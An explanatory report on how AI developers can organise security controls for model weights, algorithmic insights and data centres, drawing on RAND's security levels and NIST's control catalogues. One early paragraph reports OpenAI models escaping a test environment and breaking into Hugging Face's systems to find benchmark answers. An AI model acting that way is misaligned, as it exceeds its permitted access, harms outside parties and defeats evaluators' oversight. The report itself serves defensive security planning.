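# Structuring security requirements for AI developers into governance, common and system-specific controls

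## What an AI developer must protect, and what a security control is

An AI developer must protect its models, and the computers it uses to train, test and serve them, against theft and tampering. Security requirements are what the developer must achieve or do to protect them. Security controls are the technical or organisational safeguards it uses to meet those requirements. Any sizeable developer runs many controls across several computer systems, and someone has to build, pay for and check each one. US federal agencies divide controls into those for the whole organisation, those shared by several systems and those specific to one system, and recent control sets for AI developers adapt that division.

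### The assets and where they live

The main concern is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Weights exist in more than one place. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from which a run can resume after a fault, and a late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. After training, the weights go wherever the model has to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND (2024), supplied much of the vocabulary now in use. It considers five environments that need protection: training, research on trained models, deployment inside the company, deployment to the public through a programming interface (API), and deployment on another organisation's premises.

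| Asset | What it consists of | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | The learned numbers, finished or part-way through training | Storage at the training cluster, research machines, inference servers, backups, sometimes a customer's own machines |
| Training code | Programs that prepare data and run the training | Code repositories, engineers' computers, the cluster |
| Algorithmic insights | The model's architecture and the methods that make training work or make it cheaper | Internal documents, code, employees' heads |
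| Training data | Material from the public web, from commercial suppliers and from the developer itself | The developer's data stores, and often the original sources too |
| Training cluster | Large numbers of AI chips with their network and management software | Data centres that the developer owns or rents |
| Inference service | The servers and software that load the weights and answer queries | Data centres with a connection to the internet |
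| Evaluation environments | Closed-off systems in which staff test what a model can do | Separate machines or cloud accounts with access to the model |

Some of these assets are easier to guard than others. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is comparatively easy to notice or block, and most people who use the weights never need to read the whole file. The architecture is far smaller, so an engineer can memorise it, and many more employees have to know it. Much of the training data was never under the developer's exclusive control. RAND therefore limited its scope to weights, while acknowledging that the other assets matter too. A developer that relies on RAND's report alone will find little guidance on protecting its code, data and research secrets.

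AI developers must also protect their evaluation environments, as an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 showed. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026) recounts how several OpenAI models escaped a testing environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to a benchmark. An evaluation environment therefore has to contain the model being tested as well as keep intruders out.

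### Why a developer cannot recall stolen weights

An AI developer cannot disable stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the copy works without any further contact with the developer.

A developer keeps control of its model by running it on computers it manages, where staff can watch for misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found users working with Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development and banned their accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. The article is mainly about models whose developers deliberately publish the weights, but someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position as someone who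 downloads published ones. Both can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safety constraints.

Running a model also costs very little compared with training one. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (fragments of words), against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief also needs the model's architecture but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Ordinary incident response can shut out an intruder and restore the service, but it cannot undo the theft of the weights, so developers depend on controls that keep a copy from leaving or catch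 it on the way out.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's authors interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get at weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
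- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate

Attackers are known to have used most of the 38 attack methods. For the rest, RAND relied on experts who either knew of secret cases or thought the attack was likely to emerge.

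The report then divides attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and scores how likely each class would be to succeed with each vector in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. In an example RAND (2024) gave when it announced the study, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, while the most sophisticated state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. The scores are rounded expert judgements, and the experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

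Security Levels 1 to 5 (SL1 to SL5) correspond to the five classes. A measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack it counters, although the sets were adjusted in further rounds with the experts.

| Level | Attackers whom a system at this level can probably stop | One typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor authentication |
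| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks (OC2) | Keep weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Let authorised users reach weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Limit the rate of outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Store weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

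Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels, SL1 and SL2, and disagreed about details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered its lists as starting points and described them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Fuller documents for SL3 and SL5 came later.

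RAND grouped its measures by subject, such as weight security and personnel security. The SL3 list includes a company-wide insider threat programme, guarded data centres and a cap on queries from one set of credentials. Different people would have to run these, and RAND left each developer to decide who.

### One rule as requirement, control, baseline and assessment

The rule that only authorised people may copy weights is a requirement, because it names a result and leaves the means open. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists laws, policies, business needs and risk assessments among the sources of requirements. A developer might adopt this rule to meet a contract, or because its own threat assessment identified theft by an employee as a risk.

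Controls are the means of meeting a rule, and even this short one needs several. The developer needs a list of authorised people, someone with the power to approve that list, permissions on the storage servers that match it, and a log of every access. It may add measures from RAND's SL3 set, such as requiring more than one person to approve a sensitive operation.

A baseline is a ready-made starting set of controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and one privacy baseline. RAND's levels can also serve as baselines, based on the strength of the attacker instead of impact. The copying rule has the same wording at every level, but the protection increases. SL1 includes access control and an access log, SL2 adds monitoring of weight copies across the company's network, and SL3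 adds approval by several people.

An assessment checks whether the controls are implemented correctly, work as intended and produce the desired outcome. For this rule, an assessor would compare the accounts that can read the weights with the approved list, try to copy a file from an account without permission, and look for the attempt in the log. RAND's SL4 set also includes automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. The assessor needs to test the outcome as well as the individual controls, because every control on the main store may pass while a forgotten copy sits on a research machine that half the company can access. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack vector.

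### The SP 800-53 catalogue

Security staff usually call NIST's catalogue SP 800-53. It dates from 2005. US federal agencies must use its controls for information systems other than national security systems, and private companies may use them voluntarily. The catalogue has 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, PS for personnel security and SR for supply chain risk management. A family contains base controls and enhancements that extend or strengthen them. An organisation that selects an enhancement must also implement its base control.

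The *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements. Nearly half belong to four families: system and communications protection (139), access control (131), system and services acquisition (108), and system and information integrity (102). Planning, the smallest family, has 11.

Many control statements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control AU-4, for example, calls for enough storage to hold audit records, and each organisation defines its own retention requirements. A developer that wants to trace a theft of weights many months later would set a long retention period. Assessors judge the control against the completed statement, so an organisation that fills in a weak value can pass with a weak control.

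NIST finalised the current release, 5.2.0, on August 27, 2025, according to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page that it still updates. The release followed an executive order on cybersecurity. It added one control and two enhancements but left the baselines unchanged. NIST says the release covers software development and deployment, including developer testing, update management and software integrity checks.

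The catalogue is largely technology-neutral, and NIST considers it usable for AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* calls the controls a common technical foundation for managing risk to AI systems, with methods similar to those for any other software. The paper comes from a project to adapt the catalogue to AI systems. NIST renamed the project COSIS in October 2026. One of the paper's five proposed use cases, for AI developers, would map the catalogue's controls to the model artefacts that NIST considers critical for security.

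### Four kinds of control

Until 2020, control statements in SP 800-53 specified whether the organisation or the information system had to satisfy them. Revision 5 removed that wording to focus the controls on outcomes. Each organisation now has to decide this itself, and NIST describes common, system-specific and hybrid approaches to implementing a control. Governance controls concern the whole organisation, and many of them are in the catalogue's Program Management family.

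A governance control sets policy, authority, responsibility or oversight for the whole organisation. One example at an AI developer is a policy that names the executive who may approve access to weights.

A common control is one that somebody provides once and several systems rely on. For example, guards at a data centre protect both the training cluster and the inference service, so neither system's owner has to hire them. NIST calls this reliance inheritance. The provider can be an outside company, as when a developer rents its data centre from a cloud provider and the two share responsibility for security. If a common control fails, it can fail for every system that inherits it.

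A system-specific control is one that a system's owner builds and runs for that system. For example, the team that runs the inference service may limit the number of queries from one set of credentials, which hinders an attacker who tries to reconstruct the model from its answers. The training cluster does not need this limit because it takes no queries from customers.

A hybrid control has a common part and a system-specific part. For instance, a central team may run the platform that collects and stores logs, while the owner of the training cluster decides which events to record, such as every read of a checkpoint.

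A control with the same wording can be of different kinds at different developers. Logging, for example, may be a common control at a small developer with one cluster and a hybrid control at a larger one. NIST therefore advises organisations to plan early in a system's life which parts of its controls will be shared, and to do so with whoever will provide them.

### Duplicated work and controls without an owner

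If a developer left every control to the owners of individual systems, five teams (training, research, internal use, the public API and evaluation) would each build a sign-on service, arrange background checks and write an incident plan. Assessors would then review much the same material five times. The five versions would also differ in quality, and an attacker could target the weakest. NIST expects that deciding in advance which controls systems will share will bring significant savings and make controls more consistent, though it doesn't estimate the size of the savings.

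Sharing can also go wrong in the opposite way, with nobody implementing the control. The evaluation team may assume that the network group blocks outgoing connections from the test environment, while the network group assumes that whoever designed the environment blocked them. Both teams then list the control in their plans as somebody else's job. Hybrid controls are especially prone to this, and NIST warns of the risk when responsibility for the two parts is unclear.

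A risk can go uncovered even when every control has a named owner. For example, a central logging service might keep records for 30 days, which is enough for the company's office systems, while the owner of the weight store, who inherits the service, would need a year of records to investigate a slow theft. Both plans could still list AU-4 as met. NIST cautions that a matching identifier does not show that a common control deals with the risk to the system that inherits it, so the system's owner has to check the values filled in for the control's blanks.

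## Governance controls for the whole organisation

Governance controls bind the whole organisation. An AI developer needs them to decide, for example, whether the weight store needs a year of access records, who pays for the storage, and who may approve keeping less. Neither the owner of the logging service nor the owner of the weight store can settle this alone, because each is responsible for only one part.

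### Two questions about every control

A developer that sorts its controls into governance, common and system-specific is combining the answers to two different questions.

The first test for a governance control is whether it sets rules for other controls or for the people who run them, such as who may approve access to weights. Other controls act directly on the asset or on access to it, as a lock, a file permission or a log does.

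The second question is who provides the control and who relies on it. Depending on the answer, a control is common, system-specific or hybrid, the only designations in NIST's catalogue. According to NIST, these designations define how widely a control applies, whether other systems can inherit it, and who is responsible for developing, implementing, assessing and authorising it. They don't show whether the control is a written policy or a piece of software. A control's wording doesn't settle its designation, but it is a better guide to the first question. For example, an instruction to appoint a security officer concerns authority in any organisation.

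Putting the two questions together gives six combinations:

| | Common | Hybrid | System-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sets policy, authority, responsibility or oversight** | A company policy on who may approve access to weights | A company classification scheme that each system's owner applies to that system's files | The evaluation team's own rule on who may start a test with internet access |
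| **Protects the asset directly** | A company sign-on service | A central logging platform for which each system's owner chooses the events to record | A limit on queries to the public API |

The evaluation team's rule is governance on a small scale, but it is not strictly a governance control because it binds only one team. Most controls that bind the whole organisation are also common controls in NIST's sense, since one office provides them and every system relies on them.

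Listing governance controls separately is still useful in practice. Guards protect every system in a data centre as soon as they start work, but a policy on access to weights has no effect until somebody sets the permissions to match. An assessor who finds the policy in order must therefore also check the controls that carry it out. Governance controls also need different owners, because an engineering team can run a sign-on service but cannot give itself authority over the research division.

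### Where governance appears in NIST's documents

FedRAMP's *Program Management (PM)* lists all 37 controls and enhancements in the catalogue's Program Management family, about ten of which deal only with personal data. The family's first control, PM-1, requires a security plan that covers the whole organisation and is approved by a senior official accountable for the risk. The plan must describe both the programme management controls and the common controls, so NIST keeps the two groups in one document but names them separately.

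These controls are easy to miss. The *PM* page on the reference site csf.tools lists PM-1 and PM-2 as belonging to no baseline. *Information Security Programs*, an unofficial online copy of text from an earlier revision of the catalogue, explains that this is because programme management controls do not depend on any particular system or impact level. A developer that only chooses a baseline for each of its systems could therefore adopt hundreds of controls without putting anyone in charge of them.

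The other 19 families also include governance, as each opens with a control on policy and procedures, such as AC-1 for access control. The organisation chooses whether to write the policy for the whole organisation, for one business process or for one system. NIST generally prefers an organisation-level policy, which may make policies at the lower levels unnecessary. It adds that merely restating a control does not amount to a policy. "Access to weights must be controlled" would not be enough, for example, because it leaves out who approves access, for how long, and what happens when somebody breaks the rule.

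NIST's other main security document, the Cybersecurity Framework, gives governance more prominence. It is a voluntary guide to the results that a security programme should achieve, and version 2.0 groups those results into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Earlier versions had only the last five, as the law firm Cooley notes in *NIST Unveils Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*. Govern covers the organisation's circumstances, its security strategy, supply chain risk, roles and authorities, policy, and oversight of the strategy (NIST, 2024). A diagram shows the functions as a wheel with Govern at the centre, because it informs how an organisation carries out the other five.

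In the framework, Govern identifies a kind of activity, and each organisation decides who performs it. The catalogue's labels common, hybrid and system-specific identify who provides a control, but not what kind of activity it involves. A developer that wants both pieces of information has to record them separately for each control.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a separate guide to the risks of AI systems, has its own Govern function for policies, roles and responsibilities. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) adapts that framework for developers of large models. It covers the protection of model weights under the Measure function, so a security team that reads only the Govern guidance would miss it.

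### The main governance controls of an AI developer

A developer needs a named senior person who answers for security and can refuse requests for exceptions. Under PM-2, an organisation appoints a senior security officer with the resources to run an organisation-wide security programme. PM-29 adds an accountable official, who aligns security with strategy and budgets, and a risk executive function, which looks at risk across the organisation. Neither control mentions a power to refuse exceptions, so a developer has to add one. Requests for exceptions tend to come from people with deadlines, such as a research lead who wants to put a checkpoint on an unapproved cluster before a launch. The company's conditions for exceptions have little effect if the research lead's own manager can waive them.

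The senior owner's staff can then classify the company's assets by how much protection each deserves. This is fairly simple for weights, because a model is a definite set of files, but harder for algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its weights report, suggests considering how complex an insight is, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from a product. An insight is also more valuable to a thief the more easily it transfers to other models and the longer competitors would take to discover it themselves. A developer may reasonably decide to protect its weights against leading intelligence agencies and its insights only against opportunistic professionals. That decision reflects the company's priorities, so the owner of one system shouldn't make it by default.

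A register of weight copies would help prevent checkpoints from being forgotten on research machines. PM-5 calls for an inventory of systems, which would list a research cluster but not the checkpoints stored on it. The Cybersecurity Framework places knowledge of assets under Identify rather than Govern, and system owners can supply the facts recorded in the register. The governance control is the rule for keeping the register, which might require every copy to have an owner, a purpose, an approver and a deletion date, and require staff to report any copy without an entry.

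The company uses vetting to decide whom to trust with access. NIST names personnel security among good candidates for common controls, since one office can check staff for every system. PL-4, a control in the catalogue's planning family, requires people to acknowledge the rules of behaviour in writing before they receive access. RAND's follow-up report adds screening of new employees at the security level meant to stop insiders, and structured exit procedures at the level before that. Exit procedures matter because people who leave keep what they have learned.

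An insider-risk programme continues that work after hiring. PM-12 requires an incident team from several disciplines, because the warning signs may be spread across departments. If an employee plans to sell a model, the personnel department may be the only one that knows about a related dispute, while the unusual downloads appear only in security's logs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list spot checks on staff and software that detects unusual behaviour. At a higher level they add compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, because irregularities may surface when the usual operator is away. Their list for the second level includes whistleblower protection, which a developer also needs because staff who fear the programme are less likely to report what they see.

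The last governance controls cover suppliers. PM-30 calls for an organisation-wide supply chain strategy, and its enhancement adds an assessment of the suppliers of critical technology. An AI developer's critical suppliers may include its cloud provider, its chip manufacturer and the volunteers who maintain a machine-learning library. RAND's experts thought that even weak attackers could exploit the open-source software on which most AI development depends. If one team connects an outside coding tool to the company's repositories, it can expose everyone's code, so the rule on who may approve such tools has to cover all teams. Engineers then carry out the technical measures, such as locking each outside program they use to an exact version.

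### Protecting knowledge in people's heads

A developer cannot leave security to its engineers alone, because it must protect algorithmic insights as well as model weights. It can keep weights on servers and off laptops, but it cannot restrict an idea that several researchers remember in the same way. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the shortest. Participants in RAND's study said that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

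Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They identified 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the earlier report on weights. The six new ones are risks from former employees, drawing information out of staff in conversation, external surveillance, internal surveillance, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights. Most of these depend on what people say or what others can see and hear. The specialists treated human intelligence gathering as the most serious threat. They also thought that amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, because these attacks rely mainly on the defender's lapses.

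The main protection the report proposes is compartmentalisation, which divides insights into groups, each with its own list of people who may know them. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, and add to the protection of the weights. The report illustrates the insight levels with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

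| Level | How the company separates insights | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It has ordinary security but no compartments | The whole recipe, from a repository open to any employee |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | A summary, after her manager asks the training team's lead |
| ISL3 | It has formal compartments with code names, separate confidentiality agreements and software that enforces access | An edited summary through a logged channel, with an alert because it is the first such transfer |
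| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | A summary with a hidden marker that identifies her copy, after two people approve it |
| ISL5 | Compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A summary on a physical storage device, after a security officer reviews it |

The largest change for the researcher comes at ISL2, where she stops receiving the recipe itself. In the example, this change requires no new technology. Her manager asks for information, and another manager decides that a summary is enough.

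Technology matters much more from ISL3 upwards, where most of the listed measures are technical. Software can refuse access to a file, record a transfer and trace a leaked copy, but it can enforce a boundary only after somebody has decided which insights belong together, who may know them and what a summary may contain. Those decisions have to cover software as well as people, because an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show a compartment's contents to someone outside it. Access systems also cannot stop a researcher from describing an idea to a former colleague in conversation. The main defences against that are training, confidentiality agreements and a sensible limit on how many people know the idea.

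These measures can hinder research and restrict staff's personal lives. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and strict compartments prevent this. ISL4 includes rules on foreign travel and an obligation to report relationships, and ISL5 may require staff to live on site. RAND's experts agreed that compartmentalisation was fundamental but disagreed about whether the benefits of the upper levels justified the loss of productivity. The study doesn't settle this, because it relied on expert judgement and did not measure how many leaks compartments prevent. Only three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks, the threat that the group ranked highest. The case for need-to-know sharing at ISL2 is still strong, because it imposes little burden and the experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels.

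### Two hard cases

A developer might require two people to approve every export of weights and use storage software that blocks the export until both approve. This looks like a governance control because it distributes authority, and like a technical control because software enforces it. RAND's follow-up report lists a similar measure, two-person access to sensitive insights, under access control.

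The developer should record two controls. The first is a governance control, made up of the rule that an export needs two approvals and the list of people who may give them. The second is the software check, which is a technical control. It is common if a central access service performs it for every weight store, and system-specific if the owner of one store built it.

The software and the list of approvers can fail independently. The software may work correctly while the list includes a manager and an assistant who signs whatever the manager signs. Even if the list is sound, an administrator may be able to bypass the software by copying the files directly from the disk. An assessor who treats them as one control is likely to test the software and never check the list.

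The other hard case is a vetting rule for a single cluster. Suppose only staff who work on the cluster that trains the company's most capable model need a deeper background check. The rule is about whom to trust, so it is a matter of governance, but it doesn't apply to the whole organisation. NIST leaves room for this by allowing policy for a single system. RAND's ISL5 likewise restricts specific insights to people with a security clearance.

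The designation of the cluster's vetting rule depends on who does the work. If the cluster's owner sets the rule and arranges the checks, the control is system-specific. If the owner decides which posts need checks and the company's personnel office carries them out, it is hybrid. It is not a governance control for the whole organisation in either case. A company policy requiring deeper vetting for every system that holds frontier weights would be such a control, and the cluster's rule would then apply that policy.

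The company-wide policy is also safer. The cluster probably relies on a central sign-on service, whose administrators could give themselves an account on the cluster. A vetting rule that covers only the cluster's own staff would not apply to those administrators. The cluster's owner usually has no authority over another department's hiring, so somebody more senior has to extend the rule to that department.

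These cases suggest that "governance" is more useful as a label for the decisions a company's leadership must make itself than as a third alternative to common and system-specific controls. Whoever carries out those decisions would have a separate entry.

### Company safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish some of these decisions in frontier safety frameworks. These policies typically describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous, what safeguards the company will then apply, and who makes the decisions. The safeguards include security measures to prevent the theft of a model or its escape from the company's control. Laws in California and the European Union now refer to the frameworks, so their wording also matters outside the companies.

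In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' safety frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and audit, was 20 per cent.

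The frameworks make few commitments about who is in charge. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, scoring 75 per cent on that criterion. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role, and the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. An outsider could not tell from such a framework whether anyone has the power to refuse an exception.

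Stelling and colleagues also criticise the companies' thresholds. They would prefer each company to tie a measurable sign of danger to a measurable standard of protection, and to pause if it cannot meet that standard. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any condition that an outsider could check.

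That criticism concerns risk tolerance in general, but it also applies to security thresholds. If a company promises protection that can "likely" stop a criminal syndicate, nobody can directly measure whether it has kept the promise, because thefts may have gone unnoticed. RAND's levels have the same weakness in their definitions, but their lists of measures are easier to check. An assessor can find out whether weights are on laptops, or whether exports need two approvals. A company could make its threshold more measurable by naming such measures, but it could then satisfy the list and still lose its weights to an attack the list does not cover.

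The paper also partly defends the companies. AI risk management is young compared with aviation safety, and some discretion may be practical when nobody knows which safeguards a future model will need. The grades measure what companies had written down by 2025, and their actual practice may be better or worse.

This defence is more convincing for thresholds than for governance. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion. The result for risk governance was 75 per cent, which was 55 percentage points above the median. This was the widest gap in the four areas they graded. Companies can appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors without waiting for a scientific advance, and some had already committed to doing so.

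## Common controls shared by several systems

Once a developer's leadership has decided who may use its model weights, the developer needs services that enforce the decision. Several systems can usually inherit the same sign-on service, encryption keys, logs and guards as common controls. According to NIST, someone other than the systems' owners develops, implements, assesses, authorises and monitors each common control.

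### How a system inherits a control

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually called SP 800-37, sets out the risk management process for US federal agencies. Other organisations may use it voluntarily. An AI developer that encrypts its stored weights might want one key management service to hold the decryption keys for its training cluster, research machines and inference servers.

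The senior security officer first designates the service as a common control and publishes it in a list that system owners can consult. Risk assessments can help the officer decide by showing whether the service would meet each system's needs and whether it would become a single point of failure. A large organisation may keep several lists, such as one for the whole company and one for a division.

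The list also names each control's provider. If a control has several providers, the entry has to specify which systems may inherit it from each one. For example, the developer's platform team might run one key service in the company's own data centres, while a cloud company runs another for rented machines. Without a clear entry, the owner of a new research cluster could easily rely on the wrong service.

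The provider then documents the service in a security plan that covers its inputs, expected behaviour and expected outputs. Here the input is a machine's request for a key, the behaviour is a check against a list of approved machines, and the output is a key or a refusal. A system owner can also see from the plan that the key service does not protect the weights once a server has decrypted them into memory.

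Qualified assessors test the service and record their findings in a report. If they find an unacceptable deficiency that the provider intends to fix, the provider writes a plan with milestones for the repair. The owners of the inheriting systems don't have to repeat the assessment or describe how the service works.

The catalogue's authorisation control, which the reference site CSF Tools reproduces in *CA-6*, requires a senior official for common controls and one for each system. The official for common controls decides whether other systems may use the key service. The system's official decides whether to accept it for that system, and must do so before the system starts operating. NIST doesn't allow officials to authorise controls they provide themselves, so the head of the platform team could not approve the team's own key service.

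After authorisation, the provider keeps monitoring the service. NIST expects system owners to have access to the provider's plans, assessment reports and repair plans, or at least to a summary. That may be enough for slow changes, but an owner who checks these documents once a month will learn of a stolen key too late. The developer should therefore agree in advance which events the provider must report directly, to whom, and how quickly. A move to a new supplier might need a month's notice. If the provider suspects that someone has copied the keys, the owners need to know immediately so that they can take servers offline and re-encrypt the weights with new keys.

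Direct notice is especially important because NIST does not require providers to know the details of the systems that inherit their controls. A provider may not realise that a routine change will harm one system, and that system's owner may not know about the change. With a record of which systems inherit which controls, the provider would at least know whom to contact.

When a common control is too weak for one of the systems, that system's owner can add a system-specific or hybrid control, or accept the greater risk with the organisation's approval. For example, if the key service releases keys to any approved server, the owner of the cluster with the most capable model could also require a second person to confirm each release.

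### Four common controls at an AI developer

The key service is one of several controls that a developer can share in this way.

| Common control | What the provider supplies | What each system's owner must still do | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Accounts, sign-on and multifactor authentication | Decide which accounts may read the system's weights | Every system that accepts a stolen or forged sign-on |
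| Key management | Storage and release of encryption keys | Protect weights after decryption | Every encrypted copy whose key the service holds |
| Central logging | Collection and storage of records, and alerts | Send the right events and check how long the service keeps them | Thefts from any system could go unnoticed |
| Physical security of a data hall | Guards, locks, cameras and visitor records | Control remote access | Every machine and disk in the hall |

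Physical security is the easiest of the four to share, because system owners don't have to configure guards or locks. An identity service can confirm who an employee is, but it protects weights only if each system's owner has set sensible permissions.

A developer can record the hall's guards and locks in two ways. NIST explains that if the hall counts as part of a system, its physical controls belong in that system's security plan. If the hall provides them as common controls, it lies outside the system's boundary, and the plan only refers to them. The second way saves each system's owner from describing the same locks, but an owner can more easily overlook a weakness in the hall, such as a shared maintenance corridor, because the details are in someone else's plan.

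### Controls from outside companies

Many AI developers rent at least some of their computing capacity, so they inherit controls from companies they do not manage. NIST holds an organisation responsible for the risks of using an outside provider. The provider can carry out every step of the process except authorisation, because someone senior in the organisation must decide whether to accept the risk. NIST wrote this rule for federal agencies but notes that executives elsewhere can apply the same idea.

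How far a developer can trust an inherited control depends on the evidence the provider supplies and on the developer's power over the provider, which is largely determined by the contract. A developer that leases an entire data centre may be able to specify who can enter and how long the operator keeps camera recordings. One that rents a few servers usually has to accept standard terms and rely on evidence such as an independent audit or a FedRAMP authorisation. It then needs to check that the evidence covers the service and location it uses.

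NIST also expects more assurance from partners who share a business goal than from partners who compete in another market. AI developers often have to deal with competitors because some of the largest cloud companies also build their own models. Google, for instance, rents out computing capacity and develops Gemini.

Outside providers have suppliers of their own. A developer may rent servers from a cloud company, which leases its building from a landlord, who hires a security firm. The developer then inherits the guards' work without having a contract with the firm. NIST calls for a chain of trust in such cases, which here would mean that each contract passes on the developer's requirements. The contracts should also require incidents to be reported back up the chain. The developer has no authority to make the security firm share information, as an executive would with departments inside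 a company.

### Operators, tenants and model owners in draft SP 800-239

Even a cloud provider with good audit reports may follow standards that don't suit AI data centres well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-53, to find where their assumptions about architecture, enforcement and visibility don't hold in AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the first public draft of NIST SP 800-239, sets out the threats to AI data centres and some possible solutions. NIST intends it as groundwork for later security guidelines.

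The draft compares AI data centres with the high-performance computers that scientists use for simulations, and divides both into four zones. The computing zone trains and runs models, and the storage zone holds data. The access zone connects the data centre to the outside, and the management zone contains the administrators' tools, including much of the monitoring and logging. Many common controls would therefore be in the management zone, and an intruder there could threaten the other three zones.

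Remote management hardware is an example of the danger. Servers contain a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart and repair them remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and can change how a server starts up. These controllers connect to the management zone over their own network. An attacker who takes over that network could bypass security software on many servers at once, whichever tenant uses them.

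Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" between three parties in a shared data centre. Tenants and users need to keep their applications and data private. Model owners need to protect their weights and algorithms. Operators need to protect the data centre from malicious code and attacks by tenants. These aims can conflict, since an operator that inspects tenants' programs for malicious code might also be able to see the weights those programs use.

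One company can have more than one of these roles. A developer that trains its model on rented machines is both a tenant and a model owner, and if it builds its own data centre, it is also the operator. The draft identifies what each party needs to protect, but it does not assign individual security measures to the parties. A developer and the operator it rents from could both follow the draft and still disagree about who should log requests to the model.

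In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein reads the draft as making the three parties share responsibility for security, but observes that the discussion of security measures emphasizes the operators' obligations more. The firm encourages companies to comment to NIST so that the final version assigns responsibilities appropriately. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it helps clients write such comments.

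The criticism is convincing for some of the duties. For example, the draft expects operators to keep records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. A company that only rents out machines can log the transfer of a file, but only the developer knows how it used the file in training. The developer should keep those records, with the operator's logs as supporting evidence.

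For other duties, only operators can do the work. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears an AI chip's memory after a task, the next tenant may be able to read what is left. Tenants who share a chip cannot check what happens before and after their session. The same applies to the firmware of shared servers and to the management network. Some of the emphasis on operators reflects the draft's subject, the computing environment that operators run.

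The draft also discusses confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of the hardware so that even the operator's staff cannot read it. A developer that uses it to run a model in a rented data centre could rely less on the operator's vetting of technicians, but would rely more on the chip maker's design. If all its data centres use the same chips, a flaw in that design could affect them all.

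The draft does not cover guards, buildings, power and cooling, suppliers or personnel, which NIST plans to address in related work. These areas include some of the controls that tenants most often inherit, so a developer that rents space still has to settle in its contract who vets the technicians and who may enter the data hall.

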